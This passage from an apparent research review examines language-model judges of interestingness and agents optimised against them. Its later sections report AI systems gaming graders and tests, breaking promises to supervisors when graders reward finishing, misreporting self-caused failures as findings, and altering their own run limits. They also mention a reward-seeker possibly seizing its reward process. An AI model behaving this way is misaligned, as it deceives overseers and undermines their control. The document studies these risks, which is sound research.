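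### Interest, difficulty and reasons

Models can also produce human-like ratings in a different way than people do. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the $R^2$ between interest and difficulty was 0.47 for the average participant. People tended to find harder problems more interesting, with many exceptions. The $R^2$ was 0.9 or higher for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and at least 0.80 for all but two of the other models. Some of the gap may come from noise in individual people's ratings, but these models seem to treat interest and difficulty as almost the same thing.

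A judge that prefers difficult tasks could still work well in a curriculum, as long as something else prevented it from choosing impossible ones. It would keep directing the agent to harder tasks, which would serve the drive for self-improvement. But it would give little weight to easy tasks, however useful. Eating, resting and collecting a tenth log are easy in most games, so a preference for difficulty would lead the judge to neglect much the same tasks as a human-like boredom with repetition would.

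Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting. The contestants rated the importance of factors such as a simple and elegant statement, and their ratings ranged from "not important" to "very important". When the researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, most models used only one or two of the possible ratings for each factor. Only two models, both from Mistral, came close to the variety in the contestants' answers.

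### Theorems and the canon

In the studies of problems, photographs and ideas, people answered a question that researchers had written. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* objects that a crowdworker given the model's instruction is in effect following the model's prompt. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, avoids this problem by using records that mathematicians made for their own purposes.

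Most of the records come from Mathlib, a library of mathematics whose proofs a computer can check. Gangloff studied about 237,000 of its theorems and three ways people single some of them out. Contributors mark 3,205 as the main results of their files. Curators put others on lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems. The library's notes refer to 1,684 by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

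The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model released in 2024. It read each theorem's statement with the name removed and rated the theorem from 0 to 9. Gangloff compared the model's ratings with a formula based on simple features of the theorem, including the length of its statement, the size of its proof and how many layers of earlier results it rests on. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a singled-out theorem above another from the same branch of mathematics.

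| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Simple features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge and features together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features had two advantages in this comparison. Gangloff fitted the features' weights to the same kind of record that the formula had to predict, while the judge had no such training. The features also include information about the proof, which the judge didn't see. When Gangloff showed the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists, by 0.820 to 0.775. Adding the features still improved the judge's scores, so these simple measurements detected something it had missed.

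Gangloff then looked for the source of the judge's lead on curated lists. If the judge had only memorized famous statements, it should do especially well on lists of landmark theorems, less well on an undergraduate syllabus, and well on named theorems. Instead, its lead was about the same on every list, and it did worse than the features on named theorems. Gangloff concludes that the lead comes from knowledge of the canon, the body of results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. Measuring the theorem itself can't provide this knowledge, because it concerns how mathematicians have treated the theorem.

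The prompt may have encouraged this by asking how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the result, on a scale from a routine technical lemma to "a famous landmark theorem". The ratings might have depended less on fame if the prompt had asked which theorem would be most enjoyable to explore.

The judge could also identify important results that were not yet part of any canon. In papers posted after its release, it ranked theorems presented in the introductions above the others with an AUROC of 0.702, slightly better than its 0.674 on older papers. It can't have memorised the newer papers, so it had presumably learned what an important theorem tends to look like.

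The judge did much worse on definitions. Contributors to Mathlib mark 2,735 of about 43,000 definitions as the main ones in their files, and the judge scored 0.549 at picking these out, barely better than guessing. Simple features of the definition scored 0.609, and measures of how much later work used it scored 0.677. For theorems, later use added almost nothing to the other features. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for the later work they make possible.

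This result bears most directly on instrumental drives, because a definition is among the closest things in mathematics to a tool. A model that knows established mathematics can recommend tools that people already use, but this one was poor at recognising useful tools from their form. The weakness would hardly show in Minecraft, where guides explain what every pickaxe is for. It would matter more in an unfamiliar world, where an agent has to work out which of its discoveries will be useful.

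The group leaders in Gu and Krenn's study, who were judging possible future work, tended to give slightly lower ratings to ideas built on highly cited concepts with many links to others. Ideas based on pairs of concepts that a separate model predicted would attract many citations averaged 2.35, compared with 2.45 for random pairs, though the difference could be due to chance. If the tendency is real, a judge that equates interest with recognised importance would steer an agent towards crowded areas that experts find less interesting.

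### Judging what models make

Open-ended agents often have to choose among tasks that a model has written, and a model's agreement with people on human-written material may not carry over to these tasks. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems, removed invalid ones by hand, and collected 360 ratings from 30 new participants. People found many of the problems interesting, and the average rating for each model's problems was between 59 and 63 out of 100. But other models were bad at predicting which problems people would find interesting. The best correlation was 0.336 ($R^2$ of about 0.11), which isn't statistically significant. The models that had agreed best with people about human-written problems did no better than the rest.

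A likely reason is that model-written problems differ from human ones. The embeddings of the two kinds formed separate clusters. Ratings of existing problems may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would judge the output of a system like *OMNI-EPIC*, where every new task comes from a model.

An archive also has to distinguish a good task from a slightly altered copy. Gangloff tested something similar with 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. Each was mixed with variants that a language model had written and a program had proved. These included special cases, weaker versions and generalisations, but not restatements. The judge ranked the original first in 34% of the groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. This small advantage suggests that the "interestingly new" filters may work better on plainly different tasks than on close variants.

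Researchers who use human raters to evaluate these systems have mostly not asked them about interest. Lu and colleagues asked people with experience of language models whether tasks invented by GPT-4o made sense, how difficult they were, whether the model had completed them, and whether that outcome was surprising. They did not ask whether the tasks were interesting, although the system had kept each one for being "interestingly new". Participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgments of success largely matched the automatic scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a score of 1 means that the scorer finds every success and reports no false ones).

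In a small extra test by Gu and Krenn, six group leaders in physics-related fields rated new ideas by PhD students, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2 without knowing the source. The average ratings were 2.47, 2.50 and 2.58 respectively, too close to separate. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so the comparison probably understates what people can do. It also tests only whether a model can produce interesting ideas, not whether GPT-5.2 could have picked out the best of them.

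### What the ratings leave open about drives

The people and models in these studies rated things to look at, read or solve. No item concerned survival, resources or control, and no rating depended on whether the rater was hungry, low on supplies or at risk of being trapped. A model could agree perfectly with people about photographs and theorems and still disagree with them about whether an agent should build a shelter. The studies also provide no evidence about goal preservation, since neither the people nor the models had a goal that an answer could threaten.

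Knowledge of the canon could still bring some drives into a model's ratings. People have written a great deal about diamonds, gold and better pickaxes, and a judge that treats fame as interest might favour them for that reason. It might then rate a tenth diamond as highly as the first, which would complicate the prediction that human interest mostly leaves out resources. A researcher could test this by adapting Mishra and colleagues' method of rewriting a problem with one thing changed. People and models would rate the same game scene with one diamond in the inventory or ten, with the agent fed or starving, and with one exit or several.

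Such a test would also need to report how much people disagree. Gangloff found that a single set of weights preserved 91% to 99% of the above-chance signal in each of the three Mathlib records, so using an average may lose little among people with similar training. But even within mathematics, individual authors had small, stable tastes of their own, and opinions about danger probably vary much more. If half the raters were eager to explore a dark cave and half wanted to avoid it, a model that gave it a middling score would match the average without representing either group. An agent trained on that score would learn a degree of caution that few of the raters shared.

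Ratings may also differ from what people would do, because calling a cave interesting costs nothing and exploring it might.

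## Studies of what people and models choose to explore

People's and models' choices show what they pursue when each attempt uses up a turn, which ratings of interestingness don't measure. Little Alchemy 2, an online game about combining items, is useful for studying these choices because it separates trying what is uncertain from gaining more options for later, two motives that usually go together.

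### Two motives in a combining game

Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time. Some pairs produce a new element, which players keep permanently. For example, fire and earth make lava. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. Some players continue for hours, though they receive no outside reward.

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, compared two explanations of how players choose. The first is that they prefer elements they have seldom used. If a player has made $T$ attempts and used element $e$ a total of $t_e$ times, the element's uncertainty value is

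$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}},$$

and a pair's value is the sum for its two elements. This is a crude stand-in for the drive for information. Elmoznino and colleagues treat information gain, $I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)$, as the ideal measure. It is the number of bits that a new observation $s_t$ adds to what the history $h_t$ already reveals about the hidden facts $\theta$ of the environment. The count in the first formula ignores what the player already knows, so an unused element scores high even if the player can easily guess what it will do.

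The second explanation is empowerment, which measures how much an agent can influence what happens next. In its general form, it is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions $a$ can carry into its later state $s'$:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(a;s').$$

An agent stuck in a pit has almost no empowerment, because it ends up in the pit whatever it does. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment in the game as the number of different elements it can help make.

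Suppose a player has made 20 attempts, using clay eleven times, life five times and space never. With natural logarithms, the three uncertainty values are 0.50, 0.71 and 1.73. The player must now choose what to combine with life.

| Pair | Uncertainty | Result | Empowerment of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and clay | 1.21 | Human | 83 |
| Life and space | 2.44 | Alien | 1 |

A player who wants to try what is uncertain should choose space, but one who wants more options should choose clay. Clay leads to a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while space leads to an alien, which leads only to a UFO.

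Players don't know these results in advance, so they have to guess. The expected empowerment of combining $A$ and $B$ is the chance that the pair works, multiplied by the average empowerment of what it might make:

$$E(A,B)=P(\text{works})\sum_i P(i\mid A,B)\,E_i.$$

If the player thinks combining life and clay has a 50% chance of working, and is sure it would make a human if it works, the pair is worth 41.5. Life and space are worth only 1, even if the player is sure they will make an alien.

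### What players chose

Brändle and colleagues analysed three weeks of play by 29,493 people, who made about 4.7 million attempts. The average player made 158 attempts and found 51 of the 720 elements, and nine players found all of them.

The researchers first had simple programs make 200 attempts each. A program guided by uncertainty did only slightly better than one that chose at random. A program guided by empowerment beat the average player, but it had access to the game's recipes. To approximate what a player could guess without them, the researchers trained two neural networks on word meanings and part of the recipe list. One predicted whether a pair would combine, and the other predicted the result. They used these predictions only for pairs left out of training.

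They then compared each pair a player chose with a random pair that the player could have chosen instead. A combination of the two motives described the choices best, with a weight of 0.38 on empowerment and 0.22 on uncertainty. The uncertainty weight is less reliable because the method couldn't fully distinguish a preference for uncertain elements from random choice. Players were also quicker to use a new element if it led to many others, and more likely to keep playing after making such elements.

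These weights probably overstate the influence of empowerment. A pair that doesn't work can't lead to further combinations, so a player who only wanted successful combinations would also appear to seek empowerment. Brändle and colleagues therefore ran a version of the analysis that compared working pairs only with other working pairs, and failures only with failures. The weight on empowerment was then 0.08. Another analysis, which controlled for the predicted chance of success, gave 0.12. The three analyses calculated empowerment differently, so their weights aren't strictly comparable, but much of the original effect may come from a wish to make something that works. The remaining effect is small, but with so much data it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

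Two smaller experiments tested whether this motive depends on knowledge of the world. In Tiny Alchemy, a simplified version of the game, 97 paid participants put a weight of 0.30 on empowerment. Another 98 played Tiny Pixels, which has identical recipes but scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Vode" and "Flut", and their weight on empowerment was −0.05. The weight on uncertainty was 0.09 in both games. People need some idea of what things are for to seek out useful ones, but not to avoid repeating themselves.

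### How language models played

Language models are trained on a lot of text about humans, clay and aliens, so they should be good at this game. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested four of them in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*. Each model received the rules, its inventory and its past attempts, and made 500 attempts per run.

| Player | Average number of elements found |
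|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

In a further test, DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human average. Both R1 and o1 are reasoning models.

The comparison with people is uneven because 90% of players stopped before 500 attempts, while the models always made all 500. The comparison therefore understates how far GPT-4o and the Llama models fell short of people, and it exaggerates o1's lead, though that lead is probably real. Tiny Alchemy offers a rough check, since its participants averaged 466 attempts and 89 elements found, but it has fewer elements and different recipes.

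Pan and colleagues estimated the two weights for each model. GPT-4o and the Llama models put almost no weight on empowerment, far less than people did. Both weights were higher for o1 than for people. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led the weaker models to try more new pairs, but most of these pairs failed and the weight on empowerment didn't change. Pan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a longer prompt with a strategy hint and instructions to reason step by step and check its past attempts. It then found 43 elements on average, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

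These results complicate the idea that a model absorbs human interests from human writing. GPT-4o was trained on far more text than any player has read, and the general knowledge in such text helps in the game, yet its moves showed almost no preference for elements with many uses. The preference did appear in o1, which had more opportunity to plan, so in o1 it may come from working out how to find more elements rather than from pretraining. But the experiment recorded only moves. If asked, GPT-4o might have called a human more interesting than an alien, and *OMNI-EPIC* uses GPT-4o to make judgments of that kind.

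### Evidence from inside the network

Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the Llama models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, 80 of them in the larger Llama. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activity into separate features, to find the features that best tracked uncertainty and empowerment. In the larger model, uncertainty correlated most strongly with a feature in layer 2 (0.73), and empowerment with one in layer 72 (0.55). The features that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model makes its choice before it has computed which elements are empowering.

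They then switched features off. Without the empowerment feature, the model put even less weight on empowerment, so the feature seems to affect its choices. Without the uncertainty feature, most of its moves were invalid, which shows that the feature matters for playing at all but provides little evidence about exploration.

The claim about timing is less convincing. The prompt shows how often the model has used an element, but the model has to infer what the element might lead to, so uncertainty would probably appear in earlier layers than empowerment even in a model that used both well. An early feature that correlates with the choice also doesn't prove that the choice is final, since later layers can still change the output. If empowerment merely appeared too late, one might expect strengthening its features to help, but doing so made the model play worse. Pan and colleagues say the underlying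 cause is unclear.

The models in this study date from 2024 and January 2025. The leading models of 2026 reason before they act, like o1, so o1 is probably a better guide to their behaviour than GPT-4o. They have also become better at games that require planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. But that game has a definite way to win, so these results don't show what a model would explore without one.

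### Choosing experiments when there is a score

Scientific research is a harder test, because an experiment can take hours and there are far more possible experiments than anyone can try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight problems from AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the results and designs the next experiment. Every run uses the same coding agent and can use up to 40 hours on a single GPU.

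Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem. The experts worked with the same coding agent and budget, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each problem served as the standard. If a model needs 20 GPU hours to match the result that the best expert reached with the full 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 15 months.

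More thinking also seems to improve these choices. An older model, Opus 5.0, became more efficient as Jaffe and Sherburn raised its reasoning effort. They also tried a version in which the model kept thinking while it waited for results, often writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at its usual maximum effort, though the difference could be due to chance.

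Even the best models didn't need original ideas to do well. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 final submissions with the published literature, and it found no entirely new component in any of them. The experts' submissions contained none either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a known method.

The models also received a score for each solution they submitted. Jaffe and Sherburn created versions of four problems that withheld the scores and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with scores, so these figures can't show whether people would have coped better than the models when scores were withheld.

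### Deciding what matters

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, many of which have no such score. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment.

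These results are compatible with those of *TasteVal*. A researcher with a score to raise can try something, check whether the score improves, and continue from there, without having to decide whether the score is worth raising. GPT-6 Astra had to work out what its pilot experiment had revealed, and it had no score to show that the most striking result was a mistake.

*TasteVal* also reports signs of the weakness that Epoch found. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It could still do well because it got frequent corrections from the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that their test doesn't cover how to choose problems worth solving, a choice that open-ended systems such as OMNI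 leave to a language model.

A clear target doesn't always make up for a lack of new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a training method that would match the gains from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the paper's gains. Combining known methods, which was enough to beat the experts in *TasteVal*, was not enough to match those gains.

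It is also hard to establish which choice of problem is right. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with the correct answers set by experienced researchers' preferences. Although its designers looked for pairs that people agree on, they estimate that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. A model that matched every answer would have learned those researchers' preferences, but the projects they prefer might not lead to the most important discoveries.

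### Information and control in a safe world

In the research experiments, models sought information mostly as a means to something else. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores, both models built their own test sets in almost every run because they needed some way to judge their progress. Bostrom expects any agent with a goal to behave this way, even without curiosity. An agent that valued information for its own sake might have used some of its computing time to investigate a surprising result that couldn't improve its score, which *TasteVal* would count as poor taste.

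Little Alchemy 2 is better evidence about curiosity, since its players have no outside reward. It also helps with a question that theories of interest left open, whether human interest includes a drive for control over future options. Players favoured elements that opened up more combinations, but someone who cared only about seeing new things would do the same, because making a human gives access to 83 new elements. One way to separate these motives would be to tell players that their next attempt is their last. A player who still preferred the human to the alien would have to like it for some reason other than the discoveries it leads to.

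The game can show how players gain control, but not how they protect it. Elements never run out and nothing can destroy them, so players have no reason to save anything or collect a second piece of clay. A bad choice wastes only one attempt and nobody can die, so careful and reckless explorers look the same, and an agent that learned from their choices wouldn't learn when to turn back. An element with many uses also resembles a tool, so the game can't show whether players like tools or like having many options.

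In the game, one player's discoveries also never reduce what is left for another, whereas much of the concern about power-seeking AI is that a system might gain options by taking them from people. A few rule changes would make the game more informative about these drives. Combinations could use up their ingredients, some pairs could destroy part of the inventory or end the game, and two players could draw on a shared supply. Researchers could then see whether people and models that like to gain options also protect the ones they have, and whether they leave any for the other player.

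## What happens when an agent is optimised against a judge of interest

An agent rewarded for interesting behaviour learns to win high ratings, unlike the sources of the photographs and theorems in the rating studies. Zhang and colleagues end their paper on OMNI with a warning about such optimisation. Based on Goodhart's law, they expect any model of interestingness to show pathologies once something is optimised against it. For example, if a task generator were fine-tuned to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting, then after enough training a high rating might no longer be a good sign that a task is interesting.

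Their remedy is to keep retraining the judge, a method they call open-endedness with human feedback. The judge would start as a pretrained language model, and people would evaluate its judgments as often as needed to provide more training data. Developers already use human feedback to teach networks to recognise things that are easier to see than to define, such as a backflip. Zhang and colleagues expect the feedback to correct poor judgments, cover skills the judge didn't understand at first, and adapt it to a particular domain. They propose this as future work and report no experiment.

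### How much there is to exploit

The danger depends on how freely a system can search for things the judge overrates. OMNI's Crafter experiments allow little of this search. The list of tasks is fixed, so the system can't add more misleading ones, and the agent's reward doesn't depend on the judge. If the judge wrongly approves a task, the agent only wastes some practice on it.

*OMNI-EPIC* leaves more room for optimisation against the judge, because the supply of new tasks is unlimited and accepted tasks become examples for later proposals. This creates a mild pressure towards whatever the judge accepts. Fine-tuning the task generator on the judge's approval would make the pressure much stronger, since every update would make the generator more likely to propose the kinds of task the judge approves.

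Agents trained directly on a model's judgments can exploit errors in those judgments. ELLM's agents, for example, collected rewards for attempting actions that made no sense. In Motif's misalignment by composition, however, the agent exploited a flaw in the game's own success check rather than in the model's judgments.

Researchers can sometimes work out in advance how an agent could exploit a hand-written reward formula. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* identifies every optimal policy for some rewards in its small test world, and shows that the noisy-TV problem persists under certain rewards for surprise, however much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Researchers have no comparable way to derive a language model's weak points, so they may learn of them only after an agent has found them.

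### Picking the best of many

Suppose a generator proposes $n$ tasks and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is $s = v + e$, the task's true interest plus the judge's error. Let the two be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected error behind a given score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[e\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s=\frac{s}{2}.$$

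When the judge's errors are ordinary noise, choosing from more candidates gives a winner with a higher score and therefore a larger error, which makes the judge look better than it is. But the winner's true interest rises as much as its error does, so selection still helps.

Now suppose that one task in 1,000 contains a trick, perhaps a description full of impressive words. These tasks have a true interest of 0, but the judge always scores them 10, well above any ordinary task. The table shows the average results.

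| Candidates | Winner's true interest without tricks | Chance that a trick wins | Winner's true interest with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but with 10,000 candidates the program does no better than picking a task at random. A designer who saw only the results up to 100 candidates would have good reason to think that more selection was better.

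*Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a paper on ranking systems, gives an identity that separates the two kinds of error. Let $w_k$ be the share of candidates of kind $k$ and $m_k$ their average error, and let a prime mark the same quantities after selection. The average error of whatever survives is

$$\sum_k m_k w_k+\sum_k m_k\,(w'_k-w_k)+\sum_k w'_k\,(m'_k-m_k).$$

For 1,000 candidates in the example, these terms are about 0.01 for the error already in the pool, 6.31 for the error from a changed mix of kinds, and 0.84 for the error from favouring lucky scores within each kind. Averaging several ratings of each task would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't change the mix, because the trick works on every rating.

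The example also shows why people should rate what the optimised system produces rather than tasks drawn at random. Someone who checks 100 random tasks has only a 10% chance of seeing a trick, so a judge retrained on those ratings might never learn to detect it. More than half of the winners of rounds with 1,000 candidates contain the trick, so a person who checked a few of them would soon notice it. The remedy proposed for OMNI should therefore work best with ratings of the system's output, though it would still fail against a trick that also fools people.

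### Evidence from language models

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested a similar setup with a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself and moral questions. After each answer, Zhong had it choose a reward from 0 to 9, without giving it criteria, and used that number to train it. Training never directly encouraged high ratings, because the model was rewarded for the rating itself only if it was valid, but answers that received high ratings became more common.

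Zhong ran this 60 times with the same prompts in the same order, using two versions of the rating question, with very different results. Some models claimed human-like feelings or professed love for the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. In one exploit, the answer praised itself as "a complete and well-structured draft" that deserved full marks, which raised the score without improving the answer.

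This is a toy project, as Zhong acknowledges, but it is closer to judging interestingness than a coding test is, because the prompt let the model decide what standard to apply. If the result carried over, two agents trained with the same judge could acquire different drives by chance. The risk should be smaller with a separate, fixed judge, because in Zhong's experiment the judge was also the learner and its standards could drift during training.

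*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games, each with a clearer loophole built in. In one, the model could influence its own evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that, outside such games, current systems routinely write code that passes only the known tests, train on test data, or play down problems in their work.

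### Learning what the grader wants

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) separates reward hacking from reward-seeking because a model can exploit a loophole without knowing that it is being graded. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game spins in circles, with no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking means working out what would be rewarded and acting accordingly. A reward-seeking model may behave well, for example by refusing to cheat on a test because it expects the grader to notice.

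This makes reward-seeking hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about either will do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader rewarded a certain behaviour and that another authority, such as its users or developers, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the rate of behaviour $f$, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

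$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive value means the model favours what the grader prefers. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models tend to recognise such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the correct authority on short programming tasks.

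They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

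The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so that belief hardly changed its behaviour. The opposite belief changed it a lot. This version could keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded.

The same trend appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Their behaviour changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

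The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project done during a course and doesn't undermine the measurements on o3, but reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce a reward-seeker that this method can detect.

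### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking grows because working out what the grader rewards is useful in many environments. If a model has 10,000 practice attempts spread evenly over ten environments, it gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks specific to each, but with 1,000 environments it gets only ten. In both cases it can practise working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000 attempts, so more varied training favours that habit over tricks that work in only one environment.

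*Physics of RL* turned this idea into a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a more general mathematical description of which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it against real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. These include reward-seeking, but also honest general skills such as arithmetic or careful reading, so the prediction doesn't imply that variety always makes a model worse.

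More varied training may not correct reward-seeking once it has developed. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add situations in which pursuing that goal earns less reward. But a reward-seeker that correctly works out what its grader rewards will score highly in those situations too, so training has nothing to penalise. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, however, treats reward-seeking as only one of several motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Some training techniques can help well-intentioned models earn nearly as much reward as reward-seekers.

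### From graders to judges of interest

The tasks in open-ended learning are varied by design. If the agents are language models and one judge scores everything they do, predicting that judge's reactions would help with every task. Training could then give an agent a drive to please the judge, even though no prompt mentions such a drive and the judge has no preference for it.

This is an extrapolation, since Højmark and colleagues studied coding and honesty. It applies least to the agents in Crafter and NetHack, which are small networks trained from scratch. They can exploit a judge as the boat exploited its score, but they have no concept of a judge to please. Language-model agents such as Voyager do have that concept, but Voyager's weights never change, so its judge can't train it to do anything.

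Some features of judged interest should make reward-seeking harder. An agent has to guess a judge's taste, whereas coding tasks contain clear clues about the grading, such as visible tests. Many judges also compare each result with an archive, so a trick should lose its value once the archive contains a few examples of it. But an agent could reuse the trick and change only how the results look. Zhang and colleagues expect an agent to exploit a measure of novelty in a similar way, with trivial solutions that look different.

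Interest is easier to fake than working code in one respect, because it is harder to check independently. A developer who suspects cheating on a coding task can run hidden tests, but the only independent check on interest is to ask people, who disagree with one another. If a task gets a high score from the judge but bores half the human raters, the agent may have exploited the judge, or the raters may just have different tastes.

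A drive to please could also involve drives from the usual list. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding modification or keeping its options open. Their method can't tell the two apart. The second kind would be acting on drives for goal preservation and control, which the prompts of open-ended systems hardly mention. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeker might try to take over the process that assigns its reward.

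Researchers could adapt the method to test this. They would train a language-model agent on judged interest, save versions from early and late in training, and make two copies of each. One copy would learn from documents that the judge gives higher scores to new tools while the developers want a map of the terrain, and the other would learn the reverse. If later versions chose what they believed the judge scored highly more often than earlier versions did, the training would have taught them to seek high scores from the judge. If they kept making tools whatever they believed about the judge, they would have absorbed a preference for tools.

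*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes a problem that would remain even if no agent ever exploited its judge. Reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Someone may rate a pickaxe as interesting because it's useful, but the agent receives only a high score for pickaxes. Collecting new human ratings wouldn't separate the two and could make the problem worse, because those ratings would also reflect the raters' beliefs about what is useful.

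### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automates machine learning research, scores its own ideas for interestingness. Its developers reported that it altered its own run limits. This looks like a drive for resources, in this case computing time, but the interestingness scoring did not necessarily cause it.

Judged interest probably had little to do with it. A score for ideas doesn't reward longer runs. But any system with an experiment to finish benefits from more time, and Bostrom's argument predicts that systems will seek means of this kind. The scores could have contributed indirectly if they favoured ambitious ideas that took longer to test. Someone could check this by choosing ideas at random from those the system rates as feasible and seeing whether it changes its limits less often.

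### Safety positions on open-ended systems

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People value an open-ended system because it produces things they didn't foresee, but this also makes it hard to list in advance what the system should avoid. Strict controls could remove the useful surprises along with the dangerous ones. Clune and Lehman later worked on OMNI, and the OMNI paper makes its hopes for powerful AI conditional on solving safety problems.

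One reply is that designers can limit what a system does without limiting what it proposes. The model in *OMNI-EPIC* can propose almost anything it can write as code, but the robot attempts it inside a physics simulator. This reply is good for research on simulated robots, but weaker for a system that has to act in the world to be useful, or for one that tries to change its own limits.

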